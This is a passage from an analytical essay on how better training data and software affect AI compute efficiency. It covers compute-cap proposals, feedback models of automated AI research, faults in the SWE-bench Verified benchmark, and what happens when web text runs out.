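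The difference matters for proposals to cap training runs. One proposal would set a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After five years, a run at the limit would be equivalent to about 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP with the original methods. If compute efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, the run would be equivalent to only 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP. But the slower rate comes from experiments that did not vary the training data. A regulator who relied on it would be assuming that a capped developer cannot make up the difference with better data.

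### Automated research on data

If AI systems take over AI research, better software could make them better researchers, who would improve the software further. Models of this feedback use a parameter r, where doubling the total research effort so far multiplies compute efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, progress accelerates even without more compute. Many estimates of r assume software progress of 3× a year. With Ho's figure of 10× and the same research effort, r would be about twice as high, since ln 10/ln 3 is 2.1. But some of the measured progress came from larger training runs, and crediting that part to research makes r too high. Overall, Ho thinks runaway progress is less likely than it seemed before the survey, but that compute limits don't rule it out.

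Accounting for data could raise or lower this estimate. Automated researchers can test many filters and mixtures on small models, build environments, and write verifiers. Ho raises the possibility that better environments alone could sustain rapid progress. Companies are planning for this kind of automation. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. However, a filter chosen in small-scale experiments can be too strict for a large run, so faster testing does not remove the need for large training runs.

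Human expertise may be another limit. Past gains in data came partly from paying more people, and a model of r that counts only researchers at AI companies leaves those people out. If their judgement is essential, automating the researchers will speed up only part of the work. Quality control is a difficult part of that work. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and 虎嗅网 reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks checked had substantive faults. AI systems that could reliably find such faults would make existing data more valuable as well as producing more of it. Where answers can't be checked automatically, as in much legal or medical work, a model that grades its own data may repeat its mistakes.

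### When text runs out

Running out of web text would affect some gains from better data much sooner than others. Filtering and remixing use existing web text directly, so their benefit would end first. Rephrasing extends the supply of text, but by how much is disputed. The supply of expert answers and training environments depends instead on wages, the number of qualified people, and how many useful tasks people can specify and check.

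A forecast would therefore be too pessimistic if it subtracted all data progress after about 2028, and too optimistic if it assumed that paid data would continue the 2019–2025 gains from web corpora. Filtering a crawl costs little and improves many subjects at once, while a lawyer's graded answers mainly improve legal work, and improving work in another profession requires new experts. Skills may transfer between professions, which would lower the cost of each additional one, but there are no public figures on how much.
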